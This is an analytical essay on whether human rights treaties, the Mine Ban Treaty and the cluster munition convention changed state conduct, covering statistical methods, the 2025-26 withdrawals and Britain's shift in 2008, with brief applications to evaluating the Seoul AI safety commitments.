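*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the American law professor Oona Hathaway, started most of the argument. Hathaway compared 166 countries over almost forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's seats in parliament. She counted each country in each year (a "country-year") separately, so the same country can appear as a non-ratifier in 1985 and a ratifier in 1995. For torture, she rated each country-year from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant).

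Ratifiers of the UN treaties had slightly better simple averages than non-ratifiers. Countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 for torture, where lower is better, compared with 2.76 for countries that hadn't. For some regional treaties, ratifiers did worse. In the Americas, ratifiers of the regional torture convention averaged 3.26, compared with 2.96 for countries that could have ratified it but hadn't.

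A government's conduct also made surprisingly little difference to whether it ratified. Hathaway reports in *The Cost of Commitment* (2003) that about 40% of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified the torture convention, roughly the same share as among countries with none. For genocide, the shares were 47% and 50%. Afghanistan and Colombia, where state torture was common, ratified the torture convention in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland waited until the second half of the 1990s.

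Repressive governments were far more careful about Article 21 of the torture convention, an optional clause that lets other states file complaints against a government only if it has separately accepted the clause. Hathaway's figures for fairly democratic countries (at least 6 out of 10 for democracy) show the difference.

| Torture rating | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted Article 21 |
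|---|---|---|
| 1 (least torture) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most torture) | 51% | 2% |

Half of the governments with the worst rating had ratified, but only one in fifty had agreed to face complaints. They seem to have known what they were signing and avoided only the part that somebody might use against them.

Averages can't show whether a treaty changed anything, because whatever leads a government to ratify may also lead it to behave well. Hathaway therefore used ordered probit, a regression method for outcomes in ranked categories, to test whether ratifiers did better or worse than expected given factors such as wealth, population, war, level of democracy and the previous year's rating. She found no treaty whose ratifiers reliably did better than expected. Ratifiers of the Genocide Convention did worse, as did ratifiers of the American torture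 convention. Full democracies, however, did better than expected after ratifying some treaties, including the one on women's political rights.

Her explanation is that ratifying lets a government take a position. If other governments and campaigners reward the position and seldom check whether the government acts on it, ratifying can relieve the pressure for reforms that would have been much harder. But she also gives two more mundane explanations. Countries with worse records may be more eager to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

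Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, also law professors, criticised her method in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003). They objected to treating ratification as the moment when a treaty starts to work. Ratification is one step in a longer process, and a government may change its police rules beforehand so that it can ratify. Hathaway's regression would treat that improvement as part of the country's earlier record, not as an effect of the treaty. Goodman and Jinks also argued that joining a treaty can open a country to scrutiny and so raise the number of recorded abuses, which means a worse rating might be a sign of progress.

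### Empty promises and the activists who use them

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. The outcome they measured was murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment by the state, rated on a five-point scale where 5 meant such abuses were rare. They drew the ratings from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. They also counted how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to.

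Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that each additional treaty a state ratified was associated with a slightly worse human rights rating (a coefficient of −0.069), after controlling for wealth, trade, population, democracy and the state's past rating. They see this as an extreme form of decoupling, the gap between policy and conduct. On their account, a repressive government ratifies as window dressing, because it gains legitimacy, knows that nobody will enforce the treaty, and can point to its ratification when critics ask for more. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

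Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that states with more NGO memberships had better ratings, with a coefficient of 0.0003 per organisation. In their model, about 230 memberships offset one treaty, and the average state had 495. They give the treaties indirect credit for this. They argue that as more governments ratified, it became harder for any of them to claim that torture was a purely domestic matter, and activists could shame a government with a promise it had never meant to keep. They call this the "paradox of empty promises." Chilean activists, for instance, worked with Amnesty International to publicise their government's forced disappearances.

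The evidence for both halves is weaker than the phrase suggests. The regression shows that governments repress less where citizens have more ties to international NGOs, but it does not show that activists there used treaties. Less repressive governments also let more such organisations operate, which would produce the same correlation. The evidence for window dressing weakened when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui gave each year its own baseline. The treaty coefficient shrank to −0.034 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero, although the NGO result held.

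### Where ratification seems to help

The political scientist Beth Simmons made the best-known case that treaties work. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she combined statistical analysis with case studies and concluded that ratification leads to better practices on average. She attributed the improvement mainly to people within each country who had a stake in the right concerned, and much less to pressure from the United Nations or other governments. According to *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018), she studied thirteen agreements and found improvement with seven. The effects were largely confined to countries that had not been stable democracies or stable autocracies throughout the post-war period.

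Simmons describes three ways ratification can matter within a country. It can put on the national agenda an issue that the government would otherwise have left alone, and it gives lawyers a text to cite in court. It can also help people to organise, because their government has publicly acknowledged the right they are demanding.

Treaties should therefore have the largest effect in partly democratic countries. In a stable autocracy, judges take orders and protest is dangerous, so a treaty is of little use. People in a stable democracy can sue and protest, but they already have most of what the treaty promises. People in partly democratic countries have both something to gain and a fair chance of gaining it.

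Researchers disagree about why governments ratify human rights treaties. Simmons thinks most of them support the treaty and expect to comply. Hafner-Burton (2012) doubts this in *International Regimes for Human Rights*, a review of the statistical research, because 99% of non-democratic states had joined at least one of the main UN treaties. According to the review, Simmons also found that governments were more likely to ratify the treaties on torture, children's rights, and civil and political rights if their neighbours had done so. This finding is relevant to norm cascades and is the kind of peer effect that hazard models are used to detect, but Simmons interprets it as social camouflage. Peers can apparently influence whether a government ratifies a treaty without changing how it behaves afterwards.

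The evidence is most discouraging for the worst abusers. In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) extended their data to 182 states and the years 1976 to 2003, and focused on the torture convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Across all states, their coefficients imply that ratifying the Covenant roughly halved the odds of a worse rating a year later in the most democratic states and roughly doubled them in the most autocratic. Ratification was also associated with better conduct where more NGOs were active, which supports the leverage argument more directly than their earlier study did.

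Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui then looked only at states that were already repressive when they ratified, with extensive political imprisonment or worse. Among these, the benefit of democracy disappeared and the benefit of NGOs nearly did. In case such governments needed more time to learn new habits and train their police, they repeated the analysis with delays of up to fifteen years, but found no effect of either treaty at any delay. Governments at the worst level of repression had about a 50% chance of improving at least a little, whether or not they had ratified.

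This is consistent with Simmons, who expected the treaties to have little effect in stable autocracies. But it means they had the least effect in the countries that needed them most.

### Who ratifies, and how researchers allow for it

All of these studies have to deal with selection effects, which are differences between signers and non-signers that existed before anyone signed. Let $Y_1$ be the rating a country would get if it ratified and $Y_0$ the rating it would get if it did not, and let $R$ be 1 for countries that did ratify and 0 for the others. The gap between the two groups' averages is then

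$$E[Y_1 \mid R=1] - E[Y_0 \mid R=0] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R=1] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid R=1] - E[Y_0 \mid R=0]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of ratification on the countries that ratified. The term in large brackets is how much the two groups would have differed even if none had ratified.

The gap between Hathaway's average torture scores, 2.70 for ratifiers and 2.76 for the rest, can be misleading because it doesn't take into account what ratifiers would have scored without the treaty. If they would have averaged 2.70 anyway, the treaty did nothing, but if they would have averaged 3.20, it improved their conduct by half a point, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

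One remedy is matching. The researcher pairs each ratifier with a non-ratifier that looked similar beforehand, for example in wealth, democracy and past torture, and compares the two. This works only if the two countries in each pair don't differ in anything else that matters. Hafner-Burton reports that Heather Smith-Cannoy used matching and still found that ratifiers of the Covenant, and especially of the torture convention, behaved worse over time. Researchers would most like to match on what each government intended when it ratified, but no dataset records that.

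The other common remedy is fixed effects, in which each country is in effect its own comparison:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta R_{it} + \gamma x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the rating of country $i$ in year $t$, $R_{it}$ is 1 once the country has ratified, and $\beta$ is the effect of ratifying. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything about the country that stays the same, such as its colonial history, and $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affects all countries alike in a given year. $x_{it}$ contains recorded circumstances such as wealth, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ contains anything left over.

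In Hathaway's study, countries that ratified the torture convention did significantly worse than expected, but the difference was no longer significant when she included country constants. Some of the apparent harm was therefore probably due to selection, because the countries that ratified were already worse in ways that her other variables missed.

Fixed effects can't remove the effect of a cause that arrives at the same time as the treaty. If a dictator falls, and the new government stops torturing people and ratifies in the same year, $\beta$ will include the effect of the change of government. Fixed effects also don't help much when governments ratify only treaties they already comply with. Jana von Stein found this pattern with the Minimum Age Convention, which restricts child labour. Its democratic members have better records mainly because democracies tended to join only if they already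 complied.

### A yardstick that gets stricter

Most of these studies rely on ratings that researchers derive from State Department and Amnesty International reports. According to those ratings, governments had become no less repressive in 35 years. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argues that the ratings are flawed because the monitors became stricter over that time, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and classifying more acts as abuse.

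Suppose a country had 1,000 cases of torture in 1980 and monitors learned of 100 of them. In 2010 it had 400 cases and monitors learned of 200. Torture has fallen by 60%, but the number of reported cases has doubled, so anyone rating the country from the reports will probably give it a worse score.

Monitoring that becomes stricter over time can also make treaties look harmful. States almost never withdraw from human rights treaties, so most country-years without ratification come early in the data, when monitors were lenient, and most country-years with ratification come late. Country-years with ratification will then tend to have worse ratings even if the treaty had no effect or helped slightly. This may be why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's treaty coefficient shrank when they gave each year its own baseline, which removes any change in strictness that applies equally to all countries.

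They had checked for a related bias. They picked 15 countries at random and, for those that had ratified the torture convention, compared the State Department's reports from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after. The space given to torture did not consistently grow. This is fairly good evidence that ratifying does not by itself attract more coverage, but it's a poor test of whether monitors would judge the same act more harshly twenty years later.

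If a rating is roughly a country's true respect for rights minus the monitors' strictness that year, it stays flat when both rise by the same amount, and more ratings of the same kind won't separate the two. To correct for strictness, Fariss added records of events such as genocides and mass killings, assuming that the standard for recording them has stayed constant. His model combines thirteen measures. It uses the event records to track changes in conduct, and if the other ratings diverge from them, it attributes the difference to stricter monitoring.

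The corrected scores show repression easing since about the 1970s. They also reverse the treaty result. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss finds that states that have ratified UN human rights treaties respect rights more than those that have not.

The correction is only as reliable as the event records it uses. Mass killings are rare, and a decline in them may reveal little about what happens in police cells. David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the older sets of ratings, and Mikhail Filippov have criticised how Fariss built the model and its reliance on limited data. Fariss replied that they had provided little evidence that the standard had stayed the same. He seems to have the stronger argument there, because information about abuses is much easier to collect than it was in the 1970s, but it is much less certain how large the correction should be.

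### Improvement that began before the treaties

Even with corrected ratings, if respect for rights rises over the same decades in which ratifications accumulate, the two will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Chilton and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, attribute the positive results of Simmons, Fariss and others to this shared upward trend.

They tested three treaties: the Covenant, the torture convention and the UN convention on discrimination against women. Their outcomes were Fariss's corrected scores and five older ratings, which gave seven treaty-outcome pairs. They first plotted the average rating for the ten years before and after each country ratified. Ratings were generally already rising before ratification and did not seem to rise faster afterward.

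A regression without controls gave positive and statistically significant results for five of the seven pairings. Chilton and Posner then ran each pairing through five models that allow for trends in different ways, including one that gives each country its own straight-line trend. Only five of the 35 results were positive and significant, and no treaty had consistently positive results. At the 10% significance level they used, we would expect one or two such results by chance. We should expect more here because ratification and conduct both change slowly, which makes standard methods overstate the precision of their estimates.

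They ran a placebo test on the five positive results. They shuffled the ratification years among countries, so that Albania, which ratified the women's convention in 1994, might get 2000 instead, and reran the regression. They did this 1,000 times. In four of the five cases, the result with the real dates was not among the most extreme 10% of the results with shuffled dates. The exception was the result for the women's convention and women's political rights, which was in the most extreme 10% but not the most extreme 5%.

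In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Stephen Chaudoin, Jude Hays and Raymond Hicks had already shown how easy it is to get such false results. They took published studies of other subjects, added membership of the World Trade Organization as a possible cause, and found "significant" effects far more often than expected by chance.

Chilton and Posner's results are strong evidence against a large, prompt improvement from ratification in the average country. They are weaker evidence against Simmons's argument, because Chilton and Posner did not test whether the effect depends on a country's institutions. But Chilton and Posner warn that researchers who try enough treaties, outcomes and groups of countries will find some positive results by chance. Goodman and Jinks would also predict an improvement that starts before ratification, if governments were preparing to ratify.

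Comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers also can't detect a benefit that reaches both. If the torture convention helped make torture disreputable everywhere, governments that never ratified would be affected too, and the year constants in a fixed-effects model would absorb the change. These studies could therefore find no treaty effect even if a norm cascade had fully succeeded. Hathaway acknowledged this possibility in 2002, and none of the later methods removes it.

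### Using these methods on other pledges

The baseline for any pledge should be conduct before the signing. For the Seoul commitments, this means finding out what each company was already doing long before May 2024. Goodman and Jinks's objection suggests setting the baseline even earlier, before drafting began, because a company that knows what it is about to promise may change its conduct in advance.

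Sixteen companies are too few for most of the regressions above, but a researcher can still use a placebo test. If a company became more thorough about model testing after signing, the researcher can check whether it also became more thorough about things the pledge doesn't cover, such as protecting customers' data. If it did, its testing may have improved because the company matured and hired more staff, rather than because it signed.

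A pledge is also more likely to change conduct where people close to the signatory can use its text to hold the signatory to it. For a government, these people are courts, opposition parties, journalists and campaigners, so a signature from a country that has them deserves more weight than one from a country that does not. Employees, shareholders and customers could do the same for a company, as could legislators who later write the pledge into law. They all need a definite commitment, and a promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" gives them very little to enforce.

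The example of Article 21 suggests checking which signatories avoid the parts of a pledge that open them to outside scrutiny. A list of companies that let independent auditors publish their findings would probably be better evidence of commitment than a list of signatories.

Finally, scores from different years have to be based on the same criteria. Organisations that score AI companies' safety policies tend to add criteria as they learn what a good policy contains. A company that has changed nothing will then lose marks, and one that has improved may appear not to have. Scorers can avoid this by applying the original criteria every year alongside the new ones, or by rescoring old documents by the new criteria. Either method would also reveal if scorers had become so used to weak thresholds that they stopped marking them down.

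## Conduct records from the landmine ban

Landmines leave a more concrete record than torture does, because armies can count their stocks and observers can watch the mines being blown up. Unlike the human rights treaties, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty therefore gives researchers more than 25 years of records on how both members and non-members treated a single weapon. Since 2025, researchers can also study long-standing members that decided to leave the treaty.

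### What the treaty forbids and who checks

The treaty covers antipersonnel mines, which go off when a person steps on them or comes close. Mines designed for vehicles remain legal. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the banned kind. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), they have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they can't use reservations to exempt themselves from parts of the text. They may keep some mines for training.

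Members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention are supposed to report on themselves every year, but the convention's *Final report* (2025) says the reporting rate "remains low". Most of what outsiders know comes from Landmine Monitor, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines created in June 1998. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states that the project isn't a formal inspection regime. Its researchers collect public information, sometimes visit affected countries, stay out of war zones, and publish annual findings on who has used, made, traded, destroyed or cleared mines. They also cover countries that never joined the convention, so readers can check whether those countries show restraint when no treaty requires it.

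The campaign for the ban also keeps the records, so they may be biased. It has a motive to publicise violations and another to make the treaty look successful, and it is hard to say which is stronger. Still, the Monitor is fairly careful with disputed cases. The 2025 edition reported "increasing indications" that Ukraine, a treaty member, was using mines, and the 2026 edition concluded that it had used them. When Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border, the Monitor recorded the accusation and Cambodia's denial, and a year later still attributed the mines to unconfirmed actors.

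### How campaigners changed military policy

Landmines were standard equipment in most armies until the 1990s. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) examines how campaigners with no military authority changed that. Part of the answer is that they made mines a political issue by publicising what the weapon did to civilians long after wars had ended. They also built networks that included sympathetic officials, who could argue for a ban from inside their own governments.

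Price emphasizes two other methods. Campaigners "grafted" the new norm onto older ones, above all the stigma attached to chemical weapons and the rule that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians, which a mine cannot do. They also demanded that governments publicly justify their use of mines. This reversed the burden of proof, because defence ministries could no longer simply say they needed mines and had to argue that the mines' usefulness outweighed the harm.

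This account explains well how governments agreed to give up mines. But Price wrote it within a year of the signing, before there was any conduct under the treaty to examine.

### Stockpiles, factories and trade

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 of the treaty's 166 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece and Ukraine were the only members that still had stocks to destroy. The other 70 or so had none, so they didn't have to do anything to comply with this part of the treaty. Of the 96 members that did have stocks to destroy, 98% had finished. Destroying mines is a better sign of commitment than signing, because a government that changes its mind afterwards has to buy or build new ones.

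Greece is a good example of decoupling. It should have finished destroying its stockpiled mines by March 2008, but it missed the deadline without leaving the treaty or openly disputing the duty. It began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, and the process stopped again in 2025.

More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 12 producers, none of them a treaty member, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight stay on the list because they haven't promised to stop for good. The visible trade has nearly disappeared too. The Monitor's main findings on transfers from mid-2024 to October 2025 were American shipments to Ukraine and Iranian advertisements of mines for export. A monitor that relies on public information would miss a secret sale, but regular exports on any scale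 would be difficult to hide.

Mine clearance has been slower. In 2014, members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five went on to complete the work. Of the 32 that still had deadlines, 26 had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. This is weak evidence about the norm, because clearance depends heavily on money and on whether the fighting has stopped.

### Restraint by countries that never joined

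The United States is the most informative non-member. It stayed out to keep mines for Korea, but behaved in many ways like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) records that the United States made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more humanitarian demining than any other country. It also began a moratorium on exports in October 1992.

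The treaty can't have caused that moratorium, which began five years earlier. The international campaign probably didn't cause it either, because six organisations founded the campaign in the same month the moratorium began. Both may have helped the moratorium last through five presidencies, although the record can't show how much.

American restraint on exporting antipersonnel mines gave way once Ukraine needed them badly enough. In June 2022 the Biden administration adopted a policy against transferring these mines, and for more than two years it sent Ukraine anti-tank mines but no antipersonnel ones. It then announced transfers of antipersonnel mines on 20 November and 2 December 2024, calling them a "limited exception". The delay and the decision to present the transfers as an exception are some evidence that the norm influenced the administration. In December 2025, Defense Secretary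 Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. His memo removed the geographical limits on American use and let commanders decide when to deploy mines that disarm themselves after a time.

### Had mines lost their military value?

A sceptic could explain nearly all of this without a norm. Perhaps armies gave up mines because they no longer needed them, and the 55 million destroyed mines were old stock nobody wanted.

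Some of the best evidence for this comes from countries that later left the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the same job, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that somebody had to watch a minefield day and night. The commander of the Estonian forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that Estonia could defend itself without leaving the treaty.

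Russia and Myanmar have both used landmines extensively, so they evidently consider them valuable. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Global Rift, says that mass use gave Russia "an asymmetric advantage". The value of mines probably depends on the war. They help an army hold a long front with too few soldiers, but they are much less useful for fighting insurgents overseas, as the United States and many of its allies were doing for most of the treaty's life. Until 2022, many countries therefore gave up little military advantage by not using mines.

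The sceptic's explanation may also partly reverse cause and effect. Latvia's commander said that his forces had been working "purposefully" towards other weapons, and the Finnish forces described adapting their operations to the restrictions. Armies that can't use mines have a reason to develop substitutes, which then make mines less valuable, so the ban may have caused some of the loss in value. The size of that effect is unknown, but low military value clearly accounts for a good part of the restraint, and a researcher shouldn't assume that commitment was tested throughout the 25 quiet years.

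### Why casualties are a poor measure

The most widely reported landmine statistic is the number of people killed or injured. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) cites the Landmine Monitor 2026 total of 6,929 for 2025, about 10% more than the year before. This increase alone does not show that the ban is failing.

However, the total covers far more than banned mines, because it includes people hurt by unexploded shells and other leftover munitions. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 and improvised mines, usually the work of armed groups, caused 2,077. Other or unidentified devices caused the remaining 42%.

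Where casualties happen is also weak evidence of who is keeping the treaty. Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602) accounted for half of the 2025 total, and neither has ever been a member. Syria's figure rose by more than half because civilians were returning home to already contaminated land after the Assad government fell. Members made up 36 of the 52 countries and areas with casualties in 2024, but many of them already had minefields on their territory when they joined.

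Casualty counts also depend on who collects them. In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) listed a preliminary figure of 745 casualties for Myanmar, less than half the number it reported in November. The same table listed 275 casualties in Ukraine, fewer than in Nigeria. Given how heavily Russia has mined Ukraine, that figure probably leaves out most military casualties.

The count of casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines is narrower and more useful. It tripled between 2020 and 2024, which fits reports of new mine-laying in Myanmar and Ukraine. Even so, it is a more reliable guide to where people are being hurt than to which governments are keeping their promises.

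### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No country had left the treaty before 2025. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing. They argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later. All five parliaments approved withdrawal, and the governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

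Nothing in the five states' diplomatic records suggested that they would leave the treaty. Until they did, all five attended its meetings, voted for the annual UN resolution promoting it, and condemned Russia's use of mines. An observer scoring them on endorsement and formal adoption in 2024 would have given them full marks.

Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said that they will produce mines. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) describes the extent of the Finnish government's plans. None of the five is among the governments that Landmine Monitor 2026 found to have used mines.

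Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty from 17 July 2025, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine was already in breach, having missed its 2010 deadline for destroying stockpiles. As a member, it also had no right to accept the American mines.

The number of member states fell from 166 to 162, rather than to 161, because Lebanon joined. It did so while there was still fighting on its territory, and NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praised its courage.

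### Three per cent, or five out of six

The five exits amount to 3% of the 166 members, a figure that understates the setback because most members were under no pressure to leave. Fiji and Costa Rica give up nothing by renouncing mines, so their membership doesn't show that the norm is strong.

A better denominator is the number of members for which the promise had become hard to keep. Six European members of NATO share a land border with Russia, including Lithuania and Poland, which border the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Five of the six left the treaty. Two treaty members outside NATO also border Russia, which brings the group to eight.

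| Treaty member bordering Russia | In NATO | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Yes | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Yes | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Yes | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Yes | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Yes | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Norway | Yes | Stayed |
| Ukraine | No | Declared a suspension from 17 July 2025 |
| Belarus | No | Stayed |

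Belarus is Russia's ally and doesn't face the same threat. That leaves seven members that do, and six of them either left or stopped regarding themselves as bound. None of the other 159 members, including Belarus, left.

Even this comparison makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because of which countries joined. Russia has 14 neighbours by land, and the other six (Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and North Korea) never became members. Countries with a dangerous neighbour often stay out and give the neighbour as the reason. A document of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) quotes Armenia making its membership conditional on similar commitments from others in the region, and Azerbaijan citing Armenia's military posture. This is the same selection effect as in the human rights studies. The treaty mostly attracted countries that had to give up little to join,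 and the 3% is an average over them.

The figure of five out of six is weakened by the fact that the five governments hardly chose independently. Four announced their decision in a joint statement, and the fifth followed within two weeks. Perhaps each government was responding to the same threat, or perhaps leaving was easier because others were leaving too. We can't tell which from the dates, and the same was true when countries were rushing to sign.

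Norway kept the promise and later formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. It may have internalised the norm more deeply than its neighbours, but it also has a much easier border with Russia to defend, about 200 kilometres in the far north, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland. We can't tell from one country which mattered more.

Some threatened members have kept to the ban, though, even while fighting opponents who ignored it. Landmine Monitor found that armed groups used mines in ten member states in 2024 and 2025, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, but it did not list those states' governments as users. Mines may be of limited use against guerrillas who hide among civilians, so this was an easier test of the ban than preparing for an invasion by a large army. Even so, counting only withdrawals from the treaty would leave out this evidence of compliance under threat.

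A retention rate for the Seoul AI commitments would likewise be more informative if it covered only companies that had a reason to break them at the time, for example because a model they were about to release had failed a safety test.

### How the other members reacted

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that peers keep a norm in place by expressing disapproval, so the peer response to the exits is part of the evidence on whether the norm is holding. The UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the African Group and at least 22 individual members expressed deep concern, but ICBL-CMC called the public reaction to that year's setbacks "relatively muted".

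The list of 22 supports that description. Only seven of the 22 are in NATO (Belgium, Canada, Germany, Norway, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom), although 26 NATO countries were staying in the treaty. Disapproval from Zambia or Peru probably mattered less to the Polish government than disapproval from other NATO allies would have.

In the final report of their December 2025 meeting in Geneva, members "noted with regret" that five states had decided to leave, and described the decision as an exercise of national sovereignty. All five took part in the meeting, which may have softened the wording. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained afterwards that the text did not reflect how serious the withdrawals were.

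The meeting was firmer with Ukraine than with the other five countries, even though Ukraine was under invasion and they were at peace. It affirmed that the treaty does not allow a member to suspend its obligations, and Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland had sent the United Nations formal objections to Ukraine's suspension. The members seem to have defended the treaty's procedures more firmly than the ban. They could accept a government wanting mines again, but not a government remaining a member while deciding for itself when the rules applied.

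### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

The exit clause, Article 20, explains much of the difference between Ukraine and the others. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a country that is at war by then remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not legally leave quickly. A government that expects to need mines in a future war has to leave while it is still at peace. This is why Finland's prime minister could announce the withdrawal and say in the same statement that Finland faced no immediate military threat. The exits show how the five governments judged the possible harm of fighting a future war without mines, which none of them had yet done.

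The five governments that withdrew evidently took their legal obligation seriously. Landmine Monitor has no inspectors, so a defence ministry could probably have bought or built a modest stock of mines without anyone noticing for some time. Instead, all five governments gave public reasons for withdrawing, accepted criticism and remained bound during the notice period.

The withdrawing governments did not accept the idea behind the treaty, that no circumstances justify using mines. Their withdrawals are good evidence that they had internalised the norm of keeping treaty promises, but equally good evidence that they had not internalised the norm against mines, at least not in the unconditional form the treaty demands.

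In one respect, secret cheating would have been a better sign for the ban, because a government that hides its mines expects other governments to be outraged by them. A government that announces a plan to make mines has decided it can live with the reaction, which in this case was mild. The stigma has therefore weakened among Russia's neighbours in NATO, but it has not yet collapsed more widely. Nine months after Poland's exit, Landmine Monitor's membership total showed no further departures, and countries close to the war, such as Romania, Slovakia and Sweden, were still members.

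An exit clause also makes a norm easier to measure, because it creates a record of when a member withdrew and its stated reason. The Seoul commitments on AI have no such clause, so a company that stops following them doesn't have to notify anyone, and its name stays on the list.

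## Case histories from the cluster munition ban

Stockpile figures and withdrawal dates show what governments did about landmines, but not why. To learn why, researchers have to trace how individual governments made their decisions. Some of the best material for this comes from a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Members of the convention promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapon. They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

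### How process tracing works

In process tracing, a researcher puts a government's public statements, its internal decisions and other people's reactions in chronological order to find out why the government changed its policy. The researcher starts with rival explanations and asks what evidence each would have left behind. If disapproval from other governments caused the change, ministers should have been worrying about it before they changed policy. If the army had lost interest in cluster munitions, the defence ministry should have been among the first to suggest giving them up.

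The value of a piece of evidence $E$ depends on how likely it was under each of two explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks peer pressure and military indifference are equally likely explanations, and then finds a memo in which the defence ministry argues for keeping the weapon. If the chance of such a memo was 60% under peer pressure and 10% under indifference, the odds become six to one in favour of peer pressure. A ministerial speech about the suffering of civilians would hardly change the odds, because ministers would give that speech in either case.

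Unlike a hazard model, process tracing can work with one government, and it can cover the weeks of bargaining before a joint signing.

The main weakness of case histories is the choice of cases. Researchers are drawn to governments that changed course dramatically, because those changes need explaining. But if campaigners put the same pressure on ten governments and one gave in, a careful history of that one will make the pressure look very powerful. Readers need to compare it with histories of governments that held out. Officials' memories are another problem, since few people recall giving way for unflattering reasons.

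### How Britain came to support the ban

*Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), by Margarita Petrova, a political scientist in Barcelona, examines Britain's agreement in May 2008 to give up every cluster munition it had. This was a hard case because British forces had used the weapons in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, the British government had resisted a full ban, and the United States, its closest ally, opposed the treaty throughout.

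Petrova's explanation has two parts. The first is rhetorical entrapment, in which campaigners exploit the tension between what a government says and what it does until it has to change one or the other.

By late 2006, British ministers had begun to distinguish "dumb" cluster munitions from newer ones that they considered reliable. In February 2007, Britain was one of 46 states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which promised a treaty against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording allowed a government to keep any weapon whose harm it considered acceptable. The following month, Britain withdrew two older types from service but kept the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device.

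That position depended on the claim that M85s rarely fail. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, and Norwegian researchers and a British explosives expert later estimated that about one in ten had not exploded. The negotiators had also written the treaty's definition so that any weapon with bomblets was banned unless someone could justify excluding it. Britain therefore had to defend the M85 by a standard it had publicly accepted, while the evidence was going against its claim.

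The final negotiations opened in Dublin in May 2008. Several retired British generals published a letter calling for a ban, while the defence ministry still wanted to keep the M85. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, told his negotiators to support a ban that covered all of Britain's cluster munitions, and the conference adopted the convention two days later.

Entrapment explains why the old position had become embarrassing. Enticement, the second part of Petrova's explanation, is why the new one appealed to governments. A government that gave way could expect praise for its leadership, which made conceding much more comfortable.

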